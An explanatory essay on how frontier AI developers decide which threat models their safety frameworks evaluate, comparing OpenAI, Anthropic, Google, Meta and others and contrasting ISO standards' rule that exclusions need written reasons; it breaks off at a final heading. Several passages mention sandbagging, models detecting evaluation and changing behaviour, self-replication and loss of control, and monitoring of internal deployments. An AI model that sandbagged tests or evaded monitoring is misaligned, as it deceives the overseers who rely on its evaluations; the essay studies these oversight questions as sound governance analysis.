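# How AI developers justify leaving threat models out of their safety evaluations

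## How a risk ends up outside a safety evaluation

Frontier AI developers are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Before releasing a new model, they usually test it for a short list of severe harms, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or attack critical infrastructure over a network. The list omits many other harms. Nobody can test a general-purpose system for everything, so someone has to choose what to test for, and for now the developers make most of those choices themselves.

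### Documents and terms

Developers start from threat models when they select which risks to evaluate. A threat model describes how an AI model could lead to a harm, including who or what causes the harm, the steps involved, and the capabilities used. In one threat model that several developers share, a person with a basic scientific education makes a known pathogen with the help of a model that supplies the expertise they lack. *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which all three companies belong, traces threat modeling to cybersecurity and national security. Analysts can begin with a catastrophe and ask how AI might enable it, or begin with a model's capabilities and ask what harm they might lead to. The Forum recommends doing both.

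A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on which severe risks it tests for, which capability levels trigger action, and what action it then takes. Examples include Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The levels, called capability thresholds, are the points at which the framework requires safeguards or a halt. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two for each risk it tracks. A model that reaches "High" needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them while it is still in development. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that Astra was the first model it had placed at the Critical level for cybersecurity, because with suitable tools it can discover and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without step-by-step human direction.

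Developers usually publish a model's test results in a system card, a report released alongside the model. Anthropic, for example, issues a system card with each new release and, every three to six months, a separate Risk Report on the overall danger from its models.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough within a stated scope. *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, written by Buhl, Hilton and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, divides it into a precise claim about what "safe" means, some evidence, and an argument that links the two. For example, a developer might argue that a model is safe to release because it failed at every laboratory task a novice would need help with. The framework is company-wide policy, and the safety case applies it to one system. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli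 and Morgan, 2026) adds that the argument is for safety "in a given context", so it gives no assurance about any other. Google requires a safety case once a model reaches one of its critical thresholds, while OpenAI's September 2026 post, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, still treats full safety cases as an aspiration.

### Where the boundary falls

Scope means the risks, models, uses and period that an evaluation or argument covers. Developers set it by choosing which kinds of harm to consider, which actors or pathways to include within each kind, which models and uses to test, and which assumptions to make in their safety argument. Any of these choices can exclude a risk, so a framework that lists biology may still leave out a fair number of biological risks.

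The most visible limit on a safety evaluation is the kind of harm it covers. OpenAI's Tracked Categories, the risks it measures at each covered deployment, are biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement. Google's list also includes nuclear and radiological weapons and "harmful manipulation", the misuse of a model to shift people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings. Manipulation is therefore a reason to test a model at Google but not at OpenAI. Google's choice is the less common one. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a research organisation that helped invent these policies, lists the threat models in twelve companies' frameworks, and only Google DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory) and the chipmaker NVIDIA have an entry for manipulation.

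A severity threshold also excludes risks, but less visibly. In the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The risks in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a second document written for legal purposes, include a model's material contribution to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion of losses, in a single incident. A chemical attack that killed two hundred people would meet the Governance Framework's threshold but fall well below the Preparedness Framework's.

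Even after listing a harm, a developer has to decide whose actions count. OpenAI's High threshold for biology and chemistry covers novices (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) who get meaningful help with known threats. Its Critical threshold covers experts who develop a dangerous new threat, or a model that can carry out the whole production cycle alone. Neither covers an expert who uses a model to produce a known pathogen more quickly. METR notes that OpenAI once rated two of its models "medium" risk for a similar reason, because they could help experts plan the production and use of known biological threats. Microsoft's framework also has a medium level for such cases. Leaving this expert out is defensible if the expert could have managed without the model. OpenAI presumably believes this, but it is an empirical claim that could be checked.

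Developers can also define a broad risk category but test only some of the pathways within it. OpenAI prioritizes biological tests and uses the results as indicators for the whole biological and chemical category, so a model's skill at chemistry may get little direct measurement. Anthropic's threshold for automated research covers energy, robotics, weapons development and AI, but the company currently evaluates only AI research. It argues that models are probably strongest there, that the ability is easier to assess, and that fast progress in AI could lead to the other dangers anyway.

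Developers also limit which models, and which uses of them, they assess. Google makes its full capability assessment before the first external deployment of a new frontier model, and repeats it for later versions only if they have changed enough to undermine the earlier conclusion. For misuse risks, it requires deployment safeguards only when outsiders will have access. This is partly reasonable, because outsiders cannot misuse a model they cannot access. But a model that acts against its developer's intentions could do damage from inside the company, so for that risk Google extends the requirement to "high-risk" internal deployments. Anthropic's Risk Reports cover every public model, but they cover an internal model only if the company judges that it poses significantly more risk from misalignment or automated research than models in earlier reports. At a minimum, this includes any model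 that Anthropic deploys for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

Events in 2026 showed that a developer can draw a boundary around uses in the wrong place. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) disclosed that the company had monitored the internal deployments and training runs it considered most dangerous, but not all runs in which models used tools. OpenAI widened the coverage after an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and after early signs that Astra might reach the Critical level. Monitoring is a safeguard and not a test, but the reasoning was similar. OpenAI covered only the uses it expected to be most dangerous, and later decided that it had covered too few.

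Assumptions are the hardest boundary to spot, because a risk can be on the list and still get no weight. Google accepts that outsiders may put far more effort into drawing out a model's abilities than its own testers do, so it wants conservative evaluations. It makes an exception for AI research, where it does not expect any other group to try significantly harder than Google itself, so it may use its own rate of progress as evidence of what a model can do. If a rival or a government did try harder with a stolen copy, Google's internal progress would not reveal it. Another common assumption concerns marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what existing tools or other models already make possible. Google may conclude that a release adds little danger if somebody else already offers an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, but this conclusion depends on the comparison remaining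 accurate.

### Four forms of omission

Developers differ as much in how they exclude risks as in which risks they exclude. In a stated exclusion, a developer names a risk and says it will not assess it under its framework. Google comes close to this with misuse by its own staff. It says that it monitors for future risks of this kind, but that background checks and access restrictions are enough for now. In May 2025, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that its ASL-3 security standard, a set of protections for models with dangerous capabilities, must withstand. It reasoned that the weapons scenario depends on large numbers of people getting unguarded access. It thought a universal jailbreak, a technique that reliably defeats a model's safeguards, was more likely to lead to this than theft by one of the few employees capable of it.

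A postponed risk is one that the developer accepts could be severe but leaves out of its binding tests until more research is done. OpenAI formally groups these risks as Research Categories, which it studies but does not measure at every deployment. They include nuclear and radiological weapons, a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own, and "sandbagging", where a model performs differently in safety tests than in real conditions. OpenAI commits to developing threat models and measurements for each and to reviewing the findings periodically, but it does not set an end date for that work.

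A reassigned risk is one that the developer moves from the framework to another company policy. Anthropic writes that catastrophic risks are not the only ones it considers important, and points to its Usage Policy, which sets rules for customers, and to its research on societal impacts. A silent omission is a risk that the framework does not mention at all. METR's table suggests possible omissions. For Meta, it lists cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks, with no entry for AI systems that escape human control. However, a company may explain such a gap in the text of its framework, so only reading the whole document can show whether a risk was silently omitted or explicitly excluded.

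A company can treat the same risk differently in different documents. Nuclear weapons are a postponed risk in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The Governance Framework lists them under chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk, but the upper two of that category's three tiers describe only biological and chemical threats. OpenAI explains there that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. Manipulation also has its own heading in the Governance Framework, but it lacks the three-tier table provided for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. OpenAI writes that monitoring after release may suit manipulation better than tests beforehand, which makes it a reassigned risk even though the framework lists it.

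The form of an omission determines how a critic can contest it. Google excludes insider misuse on the claim that ordinary staff controls are sufficient, and a single well-documented failure would be evidence against that claim. A developer that postpones a risk has already conceded that the harm might be severe, so the dispute narrows to whether a usable test exists yet, and a critic who builds one has largely won it. When a developer reassigns a risk to another policy, a critic can check whether that policy contains any threshold and whether anyone can stop a release under it. Monitoring after release cannot stop a release by itself, because the model is already out. Saying nothing about a risk takes a developer the least effort and is the hardest omission to contest, because there is no stated reason to rebut and the critic must first persuade the developer that the risk deserved a mention.

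### From voluntary policies to legal duties

Frameworks are only about three years old. METR introduced the concept in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) summarises the original commitment as a promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that would keep the risk acceptable. OpenAI released a trial version of its Preparedness Framework before the end of 2023. Google DeepMind dates the first version of its framework to 17 May 2024. Sixteen companies agreed to publish such policies at the AI Seoul Summit that month, and four more joined later. By December 2025, METR counted twelve companies that had published one.

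The companies have revised these documents often, and the revisions moved risks in and out of scope. In October 2024 Anthropic downgraded autonomous replication from a threshold that triggered stronger safeguards to a "checkpoint" that prompts further evaluation, because it had decided that the abilities it first had in mind did not warrant the stronger safeguards. In April 2025 OpenAI split an older category, Model Autonomy, into three, keeping self-improvement as a Tracked Category and making the other two Research Categories. Fortune (2025) reported that some safety experts praised the update's clearer risk categories while others voiced concern. In September 2025 Google instead added a risk, harmful manipulation (Axios, *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). In April 2026 it added lower "tracked" levels for harms that are significant but not severe,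 but only for weapons and misalignment.

In its February 2026 rewrite, Anthropic began separating what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. It says it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations on its own. It fears that if careful developers pause while others continue, those with the weakest protections will set the pace. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would extend the Preparedness Framework to cover training as well as deployment.

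Legislators meanwhile built on the voluntary documents. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes them as a foundation for California's Senate Bill 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. The California law requires large frontier developers to write, publish and follow a framework. OpenAI responded in May 2026 with the Governance Framework, and kept the Preparedness Framework as the statement of its own approach. Anthropic also uses separate documents for legal requirements that differ from its policy. An outsider may therefore have to compare two lists of risks to find out what a company leaves out.

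Developers, standards bodies and lawmakers disagree on who should list the risks to evaluate. Developers hold that they should choose the risks themselves, using their own criteria. OpenAI has published five such criteria. Management-system standards start from a fixed list, and an organisation seeking certification must justify each item it includes or excludes in a document called the Statement of Applicability. Lawmakers have fixed part of the list themselves, so companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI must assess certain risks even if their own criteria would leave them out.

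## The developers' case for testing only a few severe risks

Developers defend their short lists of risks by pointing to what their frameworks require them to do. When a model reaches the Critical level, OpenAI has to halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards for that level. Few people would want the same response to a chatbot that gives bad legal advice. If one rule covered both, the company would have to either stop work constantly or weaken the response until it was inadequate for a possible pandemic.

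### Exceptional measures for exceptional risks

The Frontier Model Forum presents the focus on a few severe risks as normal practice in dangerous industries. Nuclear energy, finance and national security all separate risks that routine management can handle from those that need exceptional precautions. In Britain's National Risk Register, for instance, an event is catastrophic if it kills more than 1,000 people or does tens of billions of pounds of damage. The Forum adds that governments broadly recognise the risks in AI developers' frameworks, and that international law covers some of them, but that views on other AI harms may differ between cultures.

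A short list also lets a company examine each risk more closely. For every Tracked Category, OpenAI maintains a threat model that its Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, has to approve. It runs automated tests on a version of each covered model that almost never refuses dangerous requests, and may then run laboratory studies or consult outside experts. By 2025 OpenAI was releasing better models more often, so it had to test them at a faster pace, and each new category would have added more tests and reviews. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced the current version, promised "a sharper focus on the specific risks that matter most".

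This argument is more convincing about senior staff's time than about testing budgets. Automated tests are fairly cheap to repeat once built, but a committee that must review twenty reports before a launch will probably read each one less closely.

This reasoning assumes that others in the company handle the risks the list leaves out. Google describes its framework as a complement to wider responsibility and safety practices. Meta accepts in its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* that some catastrophic harms may not meet its criteria, for example because they unfold gradually or can be partly repaired. It calls these harms serious and leaves them to other safety and integrity processes. Meta also requires a risk review for new launches, so a risk outside the framework could still hold up a release. However, the framework doesn't specify what level of risk would require Meta to do so.

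Exceptional measures can hold up a developer's research, as OpenAI reported in August 2026. On 7 August it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra. It paused the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls and continued the rest. Eleven days later it disclosed that it had also stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Monitoring needed extra computing power equal to roughly a fifth of what the monitored models used, and OpenAI wrote that meeting the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays" to its research.

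No company would accept this much disruption for every flaw in a model, which supports the developers' argument. But OpenAI stopped only some activities, tightened others and let the rest continue, which weakens the argument. Google's policy also provides for different degrees of response, since its "tracked" levels call for proportionate safeguards. If a framework can include mild measures, the drastic ones are a poor reason to leave out lesser risks. A developer could reply that a policy with many grades turns into ordinary risk management, and that a framework is valuable because it has a few clear tripwires.

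The tripwires are not always that clear, though. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post in the newsletter AI Lab Watch, calls the 2025 version better than its predecessor but "underspecified". OpenAI generally does not say how confident it must be that its safeguards work, so the post concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". For Critical models, OpenAI promised to halt until it had specified adequate safeguards, but it left itself to decide what would be adequate. Pausing only part of the work on Astra fits that promise if the new security controls count as the safeguards OpenAI promised to specify.

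### What a risk needs to qualify

The Frontier Model Forum lists four features of the risks that belong in a framework: heightened marginal risk, severity and scale, credibility, and velocity and irreversibility. OpenAI has five criteria, requiring a risk to be plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. OpenAI credits an earlier Meta framework as an influence, and Meta's current criteria are nearly the same, except that Meta says "catastrophic" instead of "severe" and has no separate criterion for measurability. The Forum is less strict than either company, calling frameworks "especially valuable" for risks with its four features, while Meta and OpenAI require a risk to meet every criterion.

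OpenAI considers a risk plausible only if it can identify a causal pathway from an AI capability to a severe harm. The claim that "AI will make terrorism worse" is too vague, but a scenario in which a novice makes a known pathogen with a model's help is specific enough. The criterion sets no minimum probability. The Frontier Model Forum likewise holds that an unlikely risk can be credible, and that the scale of some disasters justifies planning for remote possibilities. It concedes that developers have little evidence because most of these harms have never happened. It says developers therefore have to allow for realistic progress in AI without becoming "overly speculative".

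A risk is measurable if OpenAI can build or borrow tests whose results closely track the potential for harm. In its biological tests, for example, OpenAI asks models for sensitive information about five stages of making a weapon, from the first idea to release. Thresholds depend on such tests. A framework is a set of promises of the form "if a model can do this, we will do that", and a company that cannot test for the "if" will not know when to act. Unlike the other four criteria, though, measurability depends on the state of the science and not on how dangerous the risk is. A risk could be deadly, sudden and new, and still end up among OpenAI's Research Categories because no good test for it exists.

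OpenAI's severity threshold is thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in losses. OpenAI says it set the threshold this high so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size. The Frontier Model Forum says developers have no standard figure, and gives tens of billions of dollars as an example of large-scale damage. A category meets OpenAI's threshold if a single plausible threat model within it involves that much harm. For example, one plausible route to a pandemic is enough to include biology, even though most misuse of a model's biology skills would hurt few people or nobody.

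An outcome is net new if nobody could bring it about with existing tools and without frontier AI. OpenAI suggests comparing against the tools available in 2021, the year before ChatGPT came out. It uses the same year in its High threshold for biology and chemistry, which concerns how much a model helps a novice who already has unlimited access to 2021's tools. Because the date stays fixed, a chatbot released in 2024 does not count as an existing tool when OpenAI assesses a model in 2026.

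The outcome also only has to be new "as described", and the description includes its scale, its cost and who causes it. Governments could make biological weapons long before 2021, but a novice making one would be new. Almost any crime that AI makes cheaper could therefore count as net new if it is described precisely enough, though almost none would under a broad description. The Frontier Model Forum uses a similar criterion, heightened marginal risk, and names search engines among the existing tools that a model has to be compared with.

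A risk meets OpenAI's last criterion if people either feel the severe harm immediately or cannot avoid it because nobody has a feasible way to undo it. The Forum calls its version "velocity and irreversibility" and adds that such risks usually give developers too little warning to react in time. This criterion does the most to justify testing before release, because if a harm builds up slowly and can be reversed, a company can release the model, watch what happens and correct the problem.

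OpenAI applies its own criteria somewhat loosely. It tracks AI self-improvement because a rapid, hard-to-follow acceleration in AI abilities would be plausible, net new and possibly irremediable. It warns that new risks would appear faster than the company could spot them, and that people might lose control of the system. That is a good reason to watch for self-improvement, but OpenAI does not explain how it would lead to thousands of deaths, as it does for a biological weapon.

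### A worked example

A risk that fails any one of the five criteria is left off the list. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a new model creates a 1% chance each year that somebody will carry out a chemical attack that kills 5,000 people in a day. Suppose it also gives faulty medical advice that is almost certain to kill 400 people over a year, a few at a time.

The attack causes an expected 0.01 × 5,000, or 50, deaths a year. The faulty advice causes about 400, eight times as many. Yet only the attack meets OpenAI's criteria for severity and speed. The advice isn't severe enough because 400 deaths is not "thousands", and it isn't fast enough because the company could correct the model partway through the year.

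There is a good case for the rule even here. Nobody can undo the attack, but the deaths from bad advice happen steadily and the company can stop them. If it notices and fixes the problem after three months, 100 people die instead of 400. If it takes six and a half weeks, about 50 die, the same as the attack's yearly average. Over a longer period the attack becomes the greater risk, because a permanent fix ends the deaths from bad advice while the danger of an attack continues. After ten years the expected toll from the attack would be 500.

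The 1% chance of an attack is also much less certain than the 400 deaths from the advice. The Frontier Model Forum notes that developers' estimates of these risks are mostly qualitative, and that any numbers often come from expert judgement because there is no historical record. If the true chance were 8%, the attack would kill as many people on average as the advice. Experts could easily be wrong by a factor of eight about something that has never happened, so it makes sense to give the attack more weight than its average death toll suggests.

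But the rule works only if somebody notices the slow harm. Four hundred deaths scattered across many hospitals might look like ordinary medical errors, and it might take years for anyone to connect them to the model. Slow harms are often easy to correct, but OpenAI's case for leaving them out depends on catching them quickly through its other policies.

The rule also sets no threshold for likelihood beyond requiring a plausible pathway. An attack with a 1 in 100,000 chance each year would pass the severity test just as easily, although its expected toll is one death every twenty years. Harms are also assessed separately, so ten unrelated problems that each killed 400 people would all fail the test, although together they would kill 4,000. Whether a single problem of that size would fail is not entirely clear, because OpenAI's definition of severe harm gives no time limit. If faulty advice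 killed 400 people a year for ten years, someone could fairly say that it had killed thousands.

One alternative is for a developer to test for a risk however quickly the harm would develop, and use speed only to decide how strict the safeguards should be. Google does something like this with harmful manipulation. It keeps manipulation on its list of risks but recommends against the most expensive security measures, partly because the harm would develop more slowly, giving society some chance to defend itself.

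### The lists compared

Developers with similar criteria have chosen similar but not identical lists of risks. The Frontier Model Forum found in June 2025 that all its members covered at least two of three areas: weapons of mass destruction, advanced cyberattacks and dangerous autonomous behaviour. The table shows six developers' lists and the baseline each uses to judge how much danger its AI adds. The entries for Amazon and Microsoft, and Anthropic's baseline, reflect the policies in force when the Forum did its survey.

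| Developer | Version and date | Risks on the list | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework, version 2, April 2025 | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI self-improvement | Tools available in 2021 |
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3, February 2026 | Chemical and biological weapons; misalignment; automated research | 2023 (earlier version) |
| Google | Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.1, April 2026 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; AI research and misalignment | No generative AI |
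| Meta | Advanced AI Scaling Framework, version 2, undated | Chemical and biological weapons; cyberattacks, including large-scale fraud; loss of control | Existing tools without general-purpose AI |
| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework, as of June 2025 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; automated AI research | Existing tools and public research |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework, as of June 2025 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; advanced autonomy | Tools now available, including open-weight models |

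The table uses the risks listed in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework because OpenAI (2026) still calls that framework "the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks. OpenAI's Governance Framework adds harmful manipulation and loss of control, which the table leaves out.

That list may soon change. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI told reporters on 18 August that it was rewriting the framework, most of which dates to 2023, because models were approaching or reaching its critical thresholds. In the 2025 version, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached a Critical level, but it rated Astra Critical on 1 September, while version 2 still applied. It does not seem to have published the rewrite by mid-November. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), dated 17 November, still has the same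 three Tracked Categories, although a new version could keep them.

METR's December 2025 survey showed no entry for loss of control at Meta, but version 2 of Meta's framework has since added one. It covers losing the ability to evaluate an AI system before deployment and losing the ability to monitor it afterwards.

Meta also treats large-scale fraud as a possible catastrophe. It describes AI that would find victims, win their trust over long conversations and launder the money, at far lower cost than today's scam operations. No other list in the table has a separate entry for fraud. Fraud fits Meta's own criteria poorly, because it takes money from one victim after another and people can recover some of their losses. Meta runs Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, where scammers look for victims, so it may know more about the problem. Meta and OpenAI share most of their criteria but disagree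 about fraud, which suggests that the choice of risks depends a good deal on who applies them.

### Who decides what is credible

The people who apply the criteria work for the developer. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group approves the threat models for tracked risks and recommends safeguards. Company leaders can accept or reject those recommendations, and a board committee oversees their decisions. At Meta, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk rate each model's risk. Both companies consult outside experts where they think it appropriate, but neither gives them a vote.

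This is a problem because adding a risk means more tests, more reports and perhaps a delayed launch for the people who decide whether to add it. The events of August 2026 showed how long a delay can last. "Credible" has no fixed meaning, so these pressures can influence which risks count as credible. Honest experts can disagree about whether a pathway is realistic, and a company under pressure to release a model may find the sceptical expert more persuasive.

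Developers can also influence, more subtly, whether a risk counts as "measurable." Whether a good test exists depends partly on whether anyone has paid for one, and developers have more money and better access to unreleased models than almost anyone else. A company that spends nothing on tests for a risk can truthfully say that it cannot measure that risk.

Requiring a risk to meet all five criteria also makes it easier to leave out a dangerous one by mistake. If a developer judges each criterion correctly 90% of the time, and its errors are independent, a risk that meets all five will get onto the list only 0.9⁵, or 59%, of the time. The real figure is probably higher, since companies think longer about the most alarming risks and their errors are unlikely to be independent. But one wrong "no" is still enough to keep a dangerous risk off the list, while a harmless one gets on only if the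 developer answers "yes" on all five.

Developers have reasonable answers to some of these objections. Somebody has to separate real dangers from speculation, and developers know their models best. If nobody could measure whether a model had crossed a threshold, the company would have to either ignore the threshold or stop work on a hunch. OpenAI promises to invest in tests for the risks it postpones, and the Forum's members hold workshops with outside specialists and draw on independent research. These practices make an honest mistake less likely, but they do less to address a conflict of interest, because the company still chooses whom to ask and what to do with the answer.

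Meta's approach to loss of control suggests that risks that seem unmeasurable can be easier to test for than they appear. Meta assumes that catastrophic harm would eventually follow if people lost control of an AI system, and it tests for the failures that would have to come first. For example, it checks whether a model can tell that it is being evaluated and whether it changes its behaviour when it can. Meta does not try to list the possible catastrophes, many of which it considers impossible to foresee. Other developers could use the same method for risks whose final harms are hard to predict. The method has limits, and Meta itself has set aside other loss-of-control scenarios for further research. But a developer that calls a risk unmeasurable may have overlooked an earlier step that it could measure.

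### Marginal risk and the rising baseline

The other main objection is that danger accumulates when every developer considers only its own model's marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to what is already available. The Frontier Model Forum calls this "risk creep": each model adds too little danger to cross a threshold, but together they add a lot. For a single release, considering only marginal risk seems like common sense, because holding back a model protects almost nobody if anyone can already download an equally capable one with no safeguards.

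Suppose the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 1%, and developers agree not to release any model that would raise it by more than 0.5 percentage points. They release ten models, each slightly more capable than the last, and each raises the chance by 0.4 points. All ten pass because each developer compares its model only with the one before, yet the yearly chance rises to 5%. If the developers had measured the increase from the original 1%, the second model would have failed, because it brought the total increase to 0.8 points.

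The baseline can also rise suddenly. The Forum warns that an irresponsible company could lower the standard for everyone else by releasing a dangerous model with weak protections, even for companies that would never have released it.

The obvious remedy is a fixed baseline, and most of the developers in the table have one for at least part of the process. Meta seems to have switched to one. In 2025 the Forum reported that Meta counted other frontier models among existing tools, which would have let the baseline rise, but the criterion in Meta's version 2 excludes general-purpose AI. Amazon and Microsoft were more exposed to a rising baseline when the Forum surveyed them, since both compared their models with whatever was available at the time.

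Fixed baselines also have drawbacks. The Frontier Model Forum argues that a company that keeps one could fall behind competitors that proceed with fewer safeguards, and that it might not be able to maintain the baseline without industry-wide standards. The world also becomes more or less dangerous for reasons unrelated to AI, so a comparison with 2021 becomes less realistic every year.

Developers have responded by using both kinds of baseline at different stages. Google uses a fixed baseline, a world without generative AI, to decide whether a model has reached a misuse threshold, so a rival's release cannot change that decision. But Google does consider rivals' models when it then judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and they may also lead it to lower its recommended security level. Google could therefore recognise the same danger but respond less strongly because of what rivals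 have released.

OpenAI attaches more conditions than Google to relaxing its safeguards. It may relax them if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a model with High or Critical capabilities but without comparable protections. It must first judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it must announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Google's framework has no equivalent of the last two conditions.

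The requirement to announce the change is valuable because it lets outsiders see when OpenAI has lowered its standards and ask why. The condition about overall risk is weaker than it sounds, because once a poorly protected model is available, the overall risk has already gone up, and relaxing the safeguards on a second model may add very little. OpenAI would be measuring the effect of its decision from that raised baseline, which is how risk creep happens.

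If two companies both followed the rule of having stronger safeguards than the other developer, they could not keep undercutting each other. But if the other company ignores the rule and has almost no safeguards, OpenAI could weaken its own a long way and still have the stronger ones. The Forum suggests that developers could commit to safeguards at least as strict as the current industry standard, and share enough information for others to check. That would stop the standard from falling further, but it would not raise one that was already too low.

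## The standards' rule that every exclusion needs a written reason

OpenAI lists ISO 27001 certification among the checks on its security. To get that certificate, a company must go through a fixed list of security measures and justify each one it omits. OpenAI has no such list for severe risks, and it explains only some of the risks that its five criteria exclude.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes management-system standards, which describe how an organisation should run part of its work. Outside auditors check whether the organisation follows them. Three of these standards have useful rules on exclusions: ISO/IEC 27001 on information security, ISO/IEC 42001 on AI management, and ISO 9001 on the quality of products and services.

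### From scope to Statement of Applicability

Suppose a small payroll company wants an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate. It first sets the scope, the part of the business the certificate will cover. Here, that is the payroll service and the staff and computers behind it. The company then assesses the risks to the information within that scope, such as a thief using a stolen password to copy customers' bank details. For each risk, it estimates the likelihood and the damage, and names a risk owner who is accountable for it.

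The company then decides whether to reduce each risk, avoid it by giving up the activity, share it with an insurer, or accept it. To reduce a risk, it chooses controls, which are measures that make the harm less likely or less serious. For stolen passwords, the control might be a second login step on the employee's phone.

The company waits until this point to compare its own controls with Annex A, a reference list of 93 controls at the back of the standard. It might come to the entry on backups, realise that a fire could destroy its only copy of the payroll records, and add a backup. SecAware's blog post *The dreaded Statement of Applicability (LONG)* (2022) describes Annex A as a "completeness test" for this reason. The certification body DQS points out that organisations can also add controls from other sources.

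The company records the outcome in its Statement of Applicability. High Table's *How to write an ISO 27001 Statement of Applicability* quotes the 2022 edition of the standard, which requires the organisation to list the necessary controls, explain why it included them, state whether they are in place, and give "the justification for excluding any of the Annex A controls". If the payroll company buys all its software, it could exclude the control on secure coding because it writes no code. An auditor then reads the Statement, checks that the controls exist, and asks about the exclusions. The risk owners have to approve the plan and accept any remaining risk.

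ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) applies the same procedure to AI. Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM)* (2026), a clause-by-clause index, shows the same order, with the scope in clause 4.3 and the risk assessment in clause 6.1.2. The AI standard's Annex A is shorter. According to SureCloud, a compliance software vendor, it has 38 controls in nine groups, and the organisation has to include or exclude each control with a documented justification. The controls cover matters such as the quality of training data and an AI system's effects on people.

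ISO revises the reference lists from time to time. According to ANSI's *ISO/IEC 27001:2013 & ISO/IEC 27001:2022 Comparison*, the 2022 edition merged 56 older controls into 24 and added 11 new ones, reducing the total from 114 to 93. Every organisation that wanted to keep its certificate then had to consider the 11 additions, including any it would not have thought of itself. Safety frameworks cannot be updated this way, because each developer maintains its own list.

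### Which reasons auditors accept

Visma Verzuim's *Statement of Applicability ISO 27001:2022* (2023) is an example of the finished document. The Dutch software company begins by saying that the document records which controls it has adopted and its reasons for any exclusions. Management then declares that it has confirmed the measures against its assessments. The scope is customer information in the development, hosting and support of the company's online software, plus the company's own information. The rest of the fifteen-page document is a table listing each control, whether it applies, the justification and the current status.

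Thomas, a company that sells psychometric tests, uses a similar table in its *Statement Of Applicability* (2025), but without a separate column for status. The first row marks the control on security policies as applicable and gives a justification, although hardly anyone would dispute that a company needs a security policy. The rule requires a reason for inclusions as well as exclusions, so every row is filled in, which makes the documents tedious to read.

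ISO/IEC 42001 mentions two grounds for excluding a control: the risk assessment found it unnecessary, or no outside requirement, such as a law, calls for it. SureCloud gives the example of a control that is critical for a bank using AI to decide on loans but irrelevant to a team that uses AI only to search its own documents. If an organisation excludes a control without a credible reason, the auditor records a finding, a formal notice of a fault that the organisation has to correct. It is harder to establish how strict auditors are in practice, since "credible" leaves them a good deal of discretion.

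A company can't exclude a control just because it hasn't set it up yet, since in the Statement it has to record whether a control is necessary separately from whether it is in place. If the payroll company needs backups but doesn't have them, it has to list them as necessary but not yet in place.

OpenAI's measurability criterion keeps a risk out of the Tracked Categories if there is no good test for it. By the standards' logic, the risk would stay on the main list with a note that the test was missing. The comparison is a little harsh on OpenAI, because anyone can buy a backup system, while a reliable test for sandbagging may take years of research. OpenAI also names its Research Categories and describes a possible response to each. But no auditor asks OpenAI about an unfinished test every year, as one would ask a company about an unfinished control.

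The 2015 edition of ISO 9001 has a stricter rule. An organisation must justify treating any requirement as inapplicable, and it may claim to meet the standard only if the exclusion doesn't affect its ability or responsibility to deliver products and services that conform. A workshop that makes parts from its customers' drawings can exclude the design requirements because it designs nothing, but a workshop that designs its own parts can't exclude them, whatever reason it gives. ISO planned a new edition for 2026, so the current wording may differ.

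An equivalent rule for AI developers would let them exclude a risk only if the exclusion didn't affect their ability or responsibility to release a safe model. A developer might be allowed to exclude a threat model that depends on laboratory equipment on the grounds that its model cannot control such equipment. It could not exclude a threat model on the grounds that it has no test for it, because without a test the developer is less able to show that its model is safe.

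### Excluding controls and excluding risks

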